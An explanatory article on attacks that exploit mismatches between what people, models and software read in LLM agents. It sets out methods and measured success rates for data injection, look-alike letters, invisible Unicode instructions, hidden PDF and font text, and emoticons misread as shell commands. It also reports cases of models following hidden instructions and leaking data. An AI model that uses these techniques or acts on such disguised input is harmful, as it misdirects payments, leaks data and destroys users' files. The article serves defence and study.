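# Semantic symbol decoupling attacks on LLM agents

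## What the attack is and where an agent is exposed to it

A semantic symbol decoupling attack targets an LLM agent, which is software that acts through a large language model (LLM). The model works with the meaning of a text, while the software around it works with exact strings of characters, such as tool names, account numbers, file paths and commands. Normally the meaning and the string match, so when the model writes that it is paying a certain supplier, the money goes to that supplier. The attacker supplies text in which they don't match, so that a person, a filter or the model understands one thing while the software does another.

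"Semantic symbol decoupling" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Researchers name the particular cases they work on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent data injection" for attacks in which an outsider's text passes for facts that the system supplied. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists "tool squatting", in which a malicious tool has nearly the same name as a legitimate one. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) presents attacks on the names that stand for actions and objects in a planning task. Other work covers emoticons that a coding model mistakes for part of a command.

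### From incoming text to a payment

An agent is a language model plus software that carries out the actions the model writes down. Suppose a small company uses an agent as its accounts assistant. It can read the company's email, look up payee records and call a payment tool. Each payee record holds a name, an ID and a bank account. An employee asks the assistant to pay the October invoice from Norvik, a supplier.

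Before that request arrives, the developer has written a system prompt that describes the tools and sets rules for their use. The agent adds the employee's request to this prompt to form the context, a running document that holds everything relevant to the task, and sends all of it to the model. The model receives the context as tokens, which are short pieces of text that it handles as numbers. It then produces more tokens one at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before.

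Part of that output may be a tool call, which is structured text that specifies an action by giving a tool name and arguments. Here the first call would probably search the inbox for Norvik. An executor, a program that carries out tool calls or commands by fixed rules, runs the search, and the agent adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, a new step begins only if the model's latest output contains a tool call. Otherwise the agent shows the user an answer or a question and waits.

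One step in this loop is easy to overlook. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a system that operates phone apps, write it as

$$a_t = \xi(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is everything the model generates at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\xi$ is a parser that extracts the action by fixed rules. The generated text can contain several sentences of sound reasoning about Norvik. None of that reaches the bank. If the account number in the extracted call belongs to somebody else, the payment service receives somebody else's account number and a correct instruction to pay it.

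Tools usually return data to the model in a format such as JSON, where braces, colons and quotation marks serve as delimiters, which mark where one piece of data ends and the next begins. A program finds those boundaries with a grammar and rejects text that breaks it. The model processes the delimiters as tokens, like the rest of the text, and infers the structure probabilistically, as it does with prose.

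### Readings, gaps and the two forms of the attack

Call what one party takes a text to say that party's reading of it. Five kinds of party read text in and around an agent: the person who sets the task or approves an action, the filter that screens incoming content, the model, the checker (a component that decides whether a proposed action may run) and the executor. Write $R_1(w)$ for the first party's reading of a text $w$ and $R_2(w)$ for the second's. There is a gap when

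$$R_1(w) \neq R_2(w)$$

and the system works only if they are equal. The attack is an input that someone has chosen because it opens a gap.

The condition about the system's needs matters because readings often differ without harm. The payment service doesn't represent what Norvik sells, and it doesn't need to. But if a checker approves a payment because the payee's name is right, the system needs the service to pay the holder of that name. A model can read the same text differently from one run to the next, so its $R$ is probabilistic. An attack on a model therefore has a success rate, whereas an attack on a fixed parser either always works or always fails.

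In one form of the attack, two readers interpret the same symbols differently. On an invoice, "1.250" euros means €1,250 by German convention but €1.25 in most programming languages. An accidental mismatch can cause an underpayment. An attacker who knows which convention each reader follows can get a person to approve the smaller sum while the software pays the larger one.

The other form uses different symbols that one reader treats as the same and another reader does not:

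$$R_1(w) = R_1(w') \quad \text{but} \quad R_2(w) \neq R_2(w')$$

Suppose the payee database holds a record for "Norvik Ltd" ($w$) and a newer one for "Norvik Limited" ($w'$). A person would take both names for one firm, and the model probably would too, but the database stores them as two rows with different bank accounts. This also meets the definition of a gap, because if the model and the database agreed on both $w$ and $w'$, the database would treat the two strings as the same firm. A reviewer can find the "1.250" gap by giving one text to two readers and comparing the results, but the duplicate supplier is found only if someone thinks to check both spellings.

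Software that interprets a model's output on its way to the user is also easy to overlook. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) examines six publicly documented attacks on deployed systems, one of which targeted a command-line application with a built-in LLM. The attacker planted an instruction in a spreadsheet cell. When the user asked about one customer, the model collected data from other rows and wrote it into its answer as an escape sequence, a string that terminal programs interpret as a control code. The model called no tool, but the macOS Terminal window displaying the answer acted on the sequence and sent out a network request containing the customers' data.

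In another of the six cases, an attacker used invisible characters to hide an instruction from the user. The attacker added them to a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. The user saw a legitimate guide to security practice and installed it, but Claude received the guide plus an instruction to run the attacker's command.

### How it differs from an injected order, and where they overlap

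Part of this attack is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source changes what a model does. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent fetches, such as a web page or an email. In the best-known kind, the text gives the model an order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, it abandons the recruiter's task and does what the applicant wants instead.

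A decoupling attack can leave the task alone. Choi and colleagues set out the difference formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the data that the system or its tools generate, $D_U$ the data that outsiders can write, and $D_A$ the attacker's addition, which always sits inside $D_U$. An injected order succeeds when the model behaves as though the addition were part of the instructions:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

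Agent data injection succeeds when the model behaves as though the addition were part of the trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The input on the left is the same in both cases. In the second case, the accounts assistant looks for the October invoice, finds one, calls the payment tool and reports that it has paid Norvik, as the employee asked, but the payment goes to the attacker's bank account.

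Choi and colleagues found that strong agent defences limited injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less, but up to half of data injections succeeded. Those defences separate instructions from data, so they can miss false data such as a wrong account number.

Invoices make the problem worse because a genuine invoice is itself a request to pay money into a stated account. A filter that looks for instructions will find one in every genuine email from Norvik. Chang and colleagues point out that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command, depending on what the user asked for. They also note that checking only which tools an agent calls is not enough, because an expected payment call can still pay the wrong account.

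Their taxonomy of prompt injection shows the overlap. Three of its nine dimensions are whether an injection stays on the user's topic, whether it changes only the content of actions and not the choice of actions, and whether it leaves the original task intact. For example, an injected line in an invoice can instruct the agent to report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. This is prompt injection in the familiar sense because it gives the agent an order. It also stays on topic and leaves the sequence of actions unchanged, but the employee's idea of the invoice no longer matches the invoice. With the skill file, the mismatch was the means of attack rather than its result, since the gap between what the user saw and what the model received delivered an ordinary malicious order.

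Choi and colleagues classify data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, which is correct under the broad definition because untrusted text did change what the model did. But a checker and an executor can also interpret a command differently when the model wrote it without any outside influence, and that gap is not prompt injection. Willison (2026) discussed on his weblog an incident in which an agent's safety classifier allowed a malware process to start and then blocked the command meant to stop it. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed, and on 30 August he called the case a "confused environment attack" instead.

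### Older attacks of the same kind

Databases had this problem first. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) traces the first public mention of SQL injection to an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. A vulnerable website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a database query written in SQL. If the answer contains the right delimiter, the database treats only the text before it as the name and runs the rest as part of the query, even though the developer expected the whole answer to be a name.

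Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's value separately, so the database engine can never interpret the value as an instruction. David C argues that nobody should expect an equivalent fix for language models, because a model has no separate categories for instructions and data and only predicts the next token. He proposes designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes go wrong, with fixed safeguards on what it can do. His argument applies to how the model reads its input, but the payment service that receives the tool call is still conventional software with typed fields, so keeping instructions and data separate still works there.

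David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", alluding to Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing information with debugging output.

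The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and could not specify which one it was using. The compiler received the name of the file to write through one mechanism, and its permission to write that file was checked through another. He recommended capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it, so that whoever names a file must already have the right to use it. The accounts assistant has a similar weakness because its authority to pay comes from the company, while the details of which account to pay may come from an email.

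The attack most closely resembles a parser differential, which Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* defines as two or more parsers interpreting the same input in different ways. One example is a bug in Android's handling of app packages, where one program verified a package and another extracted it. The extracting program read the field for the length of an optional header as a positive number, but the verifier read it as a signed number. A large enough value came out as −3, and the verifier looked for the contents in the wrong place. An attacker could therefore have the verifier approve harmless bytes while the other program installed malicious ones. In a 2003 Internet Explorer flaw, the mismatch misled a human reader. The code that displayed a site's name stopped partway through a crafted address, but the code that fetched the page read to the end, so the user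 saw a trusted name above a hostile page.

Ali and Smith start with a simple model in which two parsers accept the same language but build different parse trees for some valid input. They have to loosen this model because, in several real cases, the input was invalid and both programs accepted it anyway. A language model is an extreme case because it accepts any string.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalised a systematic way of looking for such bugs, the "parse tree differential attack", which feeds one input to two parsers and compares the trees. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) explains that no algorithm can decide, for context-free grammars in general, whether two of them describe the same language. An algorithm does exist for the simpler deterministic kind, which can cover formats like JSON. That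 is a reason to keep formats simple wherever two programs have to agree, such as a checker and an executor. It doesn't help with the model, which has no grammar to compare. Android's eventual fix, handling the package with the same parser in both places, is likewise available to two programs but not to an employee and a bank.

### The accounts assistant, hand-over by hand-over

Between the employee's request and the final report, text changes hands nine times.

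| Hand-over | Who reads it | By what rules | Who can write to it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | Model | Likely meaning in context | Employee | Wrong supplier or wrong month |
| Incoming email to the filter | Filter | Known patterns or a trained classifier | Anyone who can email the company | Hostile text gets in, or a real invoice disappears |
| Email search result to the model | Model | Likely meaning, including where each field begins and ends | Mail service (message ID, sender address); sender (subject, body, attachments) | A false invoice or false sender becomes part of the task |
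| Search term to the payee database | Database | Exact comparison, or the looser matching that the developer chose | Model, often copying from the email | No record, or another firm's record |
| Payee record to the model | Model | Likely meaning | Accounts staff; suppliers too, if they can edit their own details | Wrong ID or bank account goes into the payment |
| Proposed payment to the checker | Checker | Fixed rules, or a second model | Model | Approval of a payment that company policy forbids |
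| Approval screen to the employee | Employee | A look at the name and the amount | Approval software, using values from the model | Consent to an account number that nobody compared |
| Payment call to the payment service | Payment service | Exact account number and amount | Model | Money leaves, perhaps for good |
| Service's reply to the model, then the report to the employee | Model, then employee | Likely meaning | Payment service; the payer or payee, in free-text references | The books show Norvik as paid until Norvik sends a reminder |

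The payment service sends the money at the eighth hand-over, and it may be the only reader in the table that makes no mistake. It receives an account number and an amount, and it pays that amount into that account. The error happened at an earlier hand-over, where the immediate harm looked small.

The fourth column needs the most careful review because the obvious answer is often incomplete. Choi and colleagues count an email's sender field as trusted, since the mail service fills it in, and its subject and body as untrusted. That is reasonable for the address, but many mail programs also show a display name, which the sender can set to anything. If the search result includes that name, part of what looks like metadata (facts that the system attaches to a message) is text the attacker wrote.

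*SPILLWAY* (2026), a proposed defence for agents that use tools, treats names, account numbers and email addresses as identity values, and takes into account whether a trusted tool returned such a value in a field meant for it. Its threat model leaves out a tool provider that writes an attacker's values into those fields. A company can be in much the same position even with honest software if it runs a portal where suppliers update their own names and bank details. A trusted tool then returns a well-formed payee record, but an outsider has written the details that determine where the money goes.

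The rows also depend on one another. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for later components accepting the output of earlier ones without checking it themselves. Its evidence comes from text-only sessions with four models in August and September 2025. None of the models had tools, so the evidence supports the pattern in what models write but gives little indication of how often real payments are misdirected. In the accounts assistant, an account number can start in the body of a stranger's email, pass through the model, and reach the payment service as a valid argument in a valid call. Neither the checker nor the bank can tell from the call alone whether the number came from the email or from the company's own records.

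## Checking for characters that people, models and programs read differently

A person, a model and a program can read the same supplier's name differently because each receives it in a different form. Software stores text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The Latin letter "o", for example, is U+006F. A person sees glyphs, the shapes that a font draws for those numbers. The model receives tokens, which a program called a tokeniser produces from the stored text.

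Nothing forces code points, glyphs and tokens to agree, and an attacker has several ways of making them differ.

| What the attacker uses | What a person sees | What the model receives | What a program that compares strings finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look-alike letter from another alphabet | The familiar name | Unusual tokens, which it may or may not connect with the familiar name | A different name |
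| Characters that display as nothing | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus extra tokens, which it may decode as a message | A longer string |
| A font, style or file layer that separates display from storage | Whatever the page draws | Whatever the extraction software returns | Usually the same text as the model |

### Look-alike letters

The Cyrillic letter "о" (U+043E) looks the same as the Latin "o" in most fonts. Researchers call such pairs homoglyphs. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a study of how writers can disguise their authorship, reports that more than 20 characters resemble the Latin "e".

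If an email to the accounts assistant spells Norvik with the Cyrillic letter, the employee reads the usual name. A payee database that compares strings exactly finds either no such supplier or a record that somebody has created under the odd spelling. The model's behaviour is harder to predict. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise many look-alikes and restore the original character, but fail on others, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. Restoring the character has a drawback in an agent, because if the model writes the ordinary spelling into its tool call, a later checker has no sign that the email contained anything strange.

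Filters that use a trained classifier have a related weakness. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. The detector caught every unaltered sample. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, let 13% of samples through. This share rose to 41% when 20% of the characters were replaced, then levelled off. This is probably because a look-alike turns a common token into a rare one, for which the detector has learned no useful statistics. These rates don't carry over to prompt-injection filters, but a filter that classifies tokens could fail for the same reason.

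Larger models aren't reliably better at resisting these attacks. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025), DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better than its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. GPT-OSS:20b, an open model from OpenAI, resisted every category of attack well. Attacks that replaced letters with ones from other alphabets succeeded 58.7% of the time on average.

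### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode includes invisible characters, including some that control how neighbouring letters join and others that set the direction of a line that mixes, say, English and Hebrew. Two papers from 2021 drew attention to their security risks. "Bad Characters", by Boucher and colleagues, attacked language-processing systems with invisible characters, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions. "Trojan Source", by Boucher and Anderson, used the direction controls in program code so that a reviewer saw the code in one order and the compiler processed it in another.

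The version aimed at language models uses the Tags block, a range of Unicode that contains invisible copies of the printable English characters. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers discovered in 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and followed instructions written in them. In August 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that such text could make Microsoft Copilot leak personal data through a hidden link.

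*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow invisible instructions. Each test was a trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and a trial counted as compliance only if the hidden answer appeared alone. Graves wrote the instruction either in tag characters or as a binary code made of two zero-width characters. The tests produced 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which were tested with and without a tool for running Python.

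Giving the models a tool to run code raised compliance from 16.9% to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.7% to 51.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2. The models wrote short programs to decode the characters, which was much easier for them than recognizing the characters directly.

Those averages, though, come mostly from trials in which the system prompt gave the model a hint. Some prompts mentioned that certain code points carried a hidden instruction, and others explained the whole encoding. When the prompt gave no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. These figures apply to a stranger who can only send an invoice. The figures from trials with hints are closer to the case of an attacker who can also write a tool's description, and so put decoding instructions into the prompt. All five models now have successors.

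The encoding that worked best also differed by provider. With hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none in tag characters, while Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects differences between tokenisers but didn't test that. A filter has to cover both kinds of character, and there are many other candidates. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tried 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and 130 of them left no visible trace. Some of those may be visible in other programs, so a reviewer can't rule out hidden characters by viewing the text in only one.

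### Text that the page doesn't show

If a file format can hide text, an attacker can use ordinary characters instead of unusual ones. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a Google Drive document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. The researcher Bargury, who wrote it, had added a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in white, size-one type. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists other methods, including zero opacity, an image placed over the text and a clipping area of zero size. It concludes that a detector shouldn't depend on recognising any particular method.

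GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in bug reports, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden this way. They confirmed 2,281 cases addressed to an AI system, of which only 43 were attacks. One attack, hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, was written as a maintenance notice. It instructed the project's own agent to copy an access token to where later steps could leak it.

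Attacks are rare on GitHub, at about one in 3.3 million items, but more than half named a specific agent that the targeted project ran. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers stripped the comments.

#### Fonts

A font file contains the drawings of the letters and a table that says which drawing belongs to which code point. In the TrueType format, as Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, the position of a drawing in the file is

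$$\text{glyph index} = \text{idDelta} + \text{code}$$

where idDelta is an offset stored in the font. Someone who changes the offset changes the shape on the screen and leaves the stored character alone. A line can then look like a copyright notice to a person while software that extracts the text gets an instruction.

Xiong and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an email tool and a document containing such a line, in this case a request for data from the user's earlier chat. The model sent people's names to the attacker in 50% of tests, and in 75% if the user had previously asked it to send a legitimate email. It never sent social security numbers when the hidden request for them was direct, but it did in 20% of tests when the request was less direct.

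That model dates from early 2025. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models graded 898 conference papers with and without a font-disguised request for a positive review at the top, and found that the effect varied widely between models. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini-3-Flash raised its score for about three-quarters. GPT-5.4 did so for 9.5%, and some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

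The trick also works in reverse, with the harmful text on the screen and the harmless text in storage. LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page whose stored text was mostly video-game fan fiction. A custom font and styling hid the fan fiction and displayed a block of apparent gibberish as readable steps for opening a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None of them found the threat, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps.

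LayerX says this can compromise "every AI system in the market", a claim that goes well beyond its tests. All 11 assistants it tested fetched and parsed the page's HTML without rendering it. An assistant that works from a screenshot would have received the dangerous text.

Most vendors called the report out of scope, mainly because the attack relies on social engineering to get the user to run the commands. Google first gave the report a high priority but closed it six weeks later for that reason, and Perplexity compared the case to a person taking bad advice from any website. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fixed the problem. The vendors' argument is reasonable for a chatbot that only gives opinions, but it is weaker when a company uses an assistant to screen pages for threats, because a "safe" verdict then determines what happens next.

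#### PDFs

Invoices usually arrive as PDFs, a format that handles drawing a page and extracting its text separately. Software draws the page using the shapes in the font. To extract the text, it first looks for a table called ToUnicode, which maps each code to a character. If there is no table, it tries the glyph names, and then the raw code. A PDF can therefore display an "R" that is extracted as an "A". A second feature, ActualText, lets the file supply replacement text for a whole passage. Both features have legitimate uses, such as search and screen readers for blind users.

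Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make what a model reads from a file differ from what a person sees. Some hide text, but others hide nothing, so a filter that looks for hidden text will miss them. One of these uses a two-column layout in which the file may store the whole left column before the right one. A person reads across the rows, but the program that extracts the text may read down the columns and pair an item with the wrong amount.

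Sixteen PDF tools each failed on some of the 25 gaps. Adobe Acrobat, one of the most consistent, returned text that differed from its own rendering in nine cases, and Pdfium did so in 22. In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent documents to seven commercial services, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each service repeated the attacker's version for 12 to 21 of the 25 gaps. A gap counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most that counted worked at least eight times. The attacker's claim never appeared in 1,260 control runs that used the same pages without manipulation.

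Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, so the same model could get different text through an API than through a chat website. For someone reviewing an agent, the PDF extractor's name and version belong in the inventory next to the model's name.

A model may notice text that people can't see on the page and still act on it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked Claude and Codex for worked answers to an algebra quiz with five printed questions. The PDF's text layer contained a sixth question that wasn't on the page, along with requests aimed at AI systems, such as one to identify their provider and version. Both assistants pointed out the extra question and then solved it correctly. They didn't visibly act on the other requests.

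Howard ran each assistant only once with the hidden text and once without, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. But the result suggests a problem with any defence that only tells the model about hidden text. Both assistants handled the obvious intrusions well, but the sixth question got through because it looked like part of their task. A hidden line item on an invoice would also look like part of the task.

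### The checks, in order

**Normalisation is the first step.** *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents should look and behave identically, like "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalents share a meaning but differ in appearance or behaviour, like "N" and the wide "Ｎ" of East Asian typography. The NFKC normalisation form converts both kinds to one standard spelling. It wasn't designed to catch look-alikes, as three disguised versions of "Norvik" show.

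| Disguise | After NFKC | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide "Ｎ" (U+FF2E) | Ordinary "Norvik" | NFKC |
| Zero-width space after the "r" (U+200B) | No change, still seven characters | Removing invisible characters |
| Cyrillic "о" (U+043E) | No change | Unicode's confusables data |

NFKC does not convert a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles, because they are different letters and the change would corrupt Russian text. Normalisation has to run before any filter or checker, because it can create characters that they look for. For example, it turns a wide "＜" into an ordinary "<".

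A scanner may also need to undo other encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against payment agents, describes an input scanner that caught look-alikes, zero-width characters and wide letters but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. The paper suggests decoding the input repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning it at every stage.

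**The next step is to remove or flag invisible characters.** *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) removes them before it maps look-alikes, which is sensible because an invisible character in the middle of a name would disrupt any comparison. Removal can bring a letter and an accent together, so the text should go through NFKC again afterwards.

Such a list can easily be incomplete. For example, the sanitiser in *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, replaces control characters, then strips direction controls and five zero-width characters, and then neutralises text that imitates speaker labels or code fences. None of its five steps removes tag characters. The last step also inserts a new zero-width character, so a later check that flags all zero-width characters would flag the sanitiser's own output.

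**Then look for mixed alphabets and confusable names.** A word that combines Latin and Cyrillic letters deserves a flag. The test misses a word written entirely in the other alphabet, however. Four Cyrillic capitals can spell something that looks exactly like COOP. For this, Unicode publishes a table of confusable characters and a method that replaces each character with a representative of its look-alike group. The result is called a skeleton. If $w$ is a name from an email, $p$ a payee on file and $s$ the skeleton function, the agent should stop when

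$$w \neq p \quad \text{but} \quad s(w) = s(p)$$

Software should use skeletons only for comparison. It should never store one or use it to choose which account to pay, because the table treats the digit 0 and the capital O as the same character, and "m" as "rn". The two tests complement each other because comparing skeletons requires a known name, while the mixed-alphabet test also works on new suppliers.

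**The final check compares the extracted text with the rendered page.** The software renders the document as an image, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result with the extractor's output. LayerX recommends this for web pages. Liu and Ming discuss it as a longer-term direction for PDFs, with the goal that the extracted text should contain no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts, and should omit nothing visible that would change the outcome of the task. Both views are necessary because, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out, a detector can miss an attack in the pixels if it reads only embedded text, or hidden objects in the file if it reads only the pixels.

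OCR makes mistakes, so comparing whole documents exactly would raise constant false alarms. For an invoice, it makes more sense to compare the payee, the account number and the total, and to send any difference to a person. The comparison has to check the order of the characters, because in one of the gaps Liu and Ming describe, the letters are right but their order is wrong.

Giving the model only the rendered image would avoid the extraction problem. Liu and Ming found signs that one commercial chat website did this for short PDFs, but for longer ones the model still received the extracted text.

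### What the checks cost

Each of these steps can damage or wrongly flag legitimate text. NFKC turns "10²" into "102". It also replaces the micro sign in "µm" with a Greek letter, so the mixed-alphabet test that follows will flag the unit. That test should check single words, because a Russian sentence may name a Western brand, and it should allow the usual combinations of scripts, because Japanese routinely combines several scripts with Latin letters.

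Legitimate text also uses invisible characters. Graves warns that stripping every zero-width character breaks Indic scripts, which need joiners, and emoji that combine several symbols. Without joiners, a family emoji splits into separate people. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters. Graves recommends targeting the patterns that the encodings produce. In the zero-width code, a 12-character instruction takes 96 invisible characters in a row, whereas a legitimate joiner usually appears alone between two letters.

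Reviewing flagged text takes time. On GitHub, after Nakibly and Babo had filtered out routine machine markers, 3.4% of all items still contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors and similar text. Of the 1,019 items that reached manual review with their second-stage classifier's attack label, only 32 were attacks. Stripping all HTML comments would have blocked the attacks in their replay, but it would also disable the hidden markers that many projects use to coordinate their own agents.

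The practical compromise is to check some fields more strictly than others. Names, account numbers and email addresses can follow strict rules, and a person can review the exceptions. Free text can keep its joiners and emoji, and the agent should store the original alongside the cleaned copy so a reviewer can see what changed.

### Image puzzles

All of these checks work only if the instruction appears as text, but NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* shows that images can also carry it. The company's red team gave models pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe, and a model interpreted them as "print hello, world" and wrote the program. A picture of a cat next to a document was interpreted as `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a trash can next to a document as a command to delete one.

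This works because newer models process images without first converting them to words. In this approach, called early fusion, an encoder turns patches of the image into the same kind of numerical vectors that represent text tokens, and the model processes both in one sequence. OCR finds no letters in such a picture, a keyword filter has nothing to match, and the rendered page is identical to the stored one. A person sees the same pictures as the model but may not read them as a command. NVIDIA advises putting the main controls on the output and requiring explicit confirmation before a sensitive action such as deleting a file.

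## Punctuation that a model takes for code

A model can also misread a message in which every character is ordinary and visible. People draw faces and soften their tone with punctuation that programming languages treat as instructions. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "emoticon semantic confusion" for the error in which a model puts a symbol the user typed for tone into a command.

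In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini to do some testing jobs, one of which creates a directory called `tmp`. The user then approves the work and tells the agent to delete the directory, ending the message with a tilde (~) to sound relaxed. In a Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands, a tilde on its own means the user's home directory. The agent deletes the home directory and everything in it.

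The tilde is a false friend between chat and code, like the German word "Gift", which means poison. The person and the model interpret it differently, and the shell then correctly carries out the model's version. Normalisation and other character checks can't help, because the tilde is exactly the character it appears to be. Emoji are less of a problem because they have their own code points, whereas emoticons use the same keyboard characters as code.

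### How the test was built

Jiang and colleagues started with a public collection of about 62,000 emoticons from online forums. They kept 20,522 that contained characters with a function in Bash (a common Unix shell), Python, SQL or JavaScript. Two experts reviewed a random 1,000 of these and accepted every one as a real emoticon that could pass for code.

The researchers then designed 21 scenarios, such as deleting files, filtering a database query and cleaning up a code repository. For each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five tasks in three versions: a single message, a conversation with an unrelated history, and a conversation that had already involved the sign's technical meaning. GPT-5.1 checked that the conversations made sense and the reference answers were correct, and 263 of the 315 templates passed. Each template had a gap at the end of the last message, and filling the gaps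 with different emoticons produced 3,757 test cases. Each template was used with about 14 emoticons, so there are far fewer distinct tasks than test cases.

The design also made mistakes more likely. It favoured emoticons that closely resembled code, and its instructions to Claude encouraged final requests that left out the object, so the emoticon stood where a file name would normally go. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but the resulting error rate is weak evidence of how often everyday messages go wrong. In the researchers' survey of 60 developers, 14 had used emoticons with a coding assistant, and two did so every day.

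### What the models wrote

Six models answered every prompt five times, which gave 112,710 answers. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether code that didn't match the reference exactly would still do the same thing. The confusion ratio is the share of answers that failed this comparison:

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(C_i \neq G_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the code in answer $i$, $G_i$ is the reference, and $\neq$ means that the two do different things. Invalid code also counts as confused. The average was 38.6%, with a low of 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a high of 43.8% for GLM-4.6. In a sample of 100 cases, human labels agreed closely with the automatic ones.

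About 91% of the confused answers were valid code, so a syntax checker would have caught only the remaining 9%. The judge rated 52% of the valid but wrong answers as high harm, meaning their side effects were broader than the reference command's or different in kind. The rating compares commands and doesn't measure actual damage. Four of the paper's examples show how much the consequences can vary.

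| What the user wanted | Sign at the end | What the model's command targeted | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the new directory `tmp` | `~` | The home directory | The user loses all their files |
| Delete `.cache_temp` | `*(★ω★)` | Everything whose name begins with `.cache_temp` | The right directory goes, along with any others that share the beginning of its name |
| Delete `.cache_temp` | `*-)` | `.cache_temp` and everything whose name ends in a hyphen | The right directory goes, and usually nothing else |
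| Remove a Docker image (a packaged program) identified earlier | `!o~o!` | An image called `!o~o!` | The command fails, because Docker doesn't allow that name |

The paper describes the `*-)` case as a threat to backups and configuration files, but none of the file names it lists ends in a hyphen. It also warns that a Docker image called `!o~o!` might exist, but Docker's naming rules don't allow that name. The tilde and the star in the first two rows are more worrying because the shell expands them into the paths of real files or directories.

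### The missing comparison

Jiang and colleagues don't report running the same prompts without the emoticons. The 38.6% is therefore the share of answers that differed from the reference when an emoticon was present, whatever the reason. The final requests were deliberately vague, so they could have several reasonable answers. A model asked to clean up a folder might choose different files from the reference even without an emoticon in the message.

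The effect of the emoticons is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{effect} = CR_{\text{with}} - CR_{\text{without}}$$

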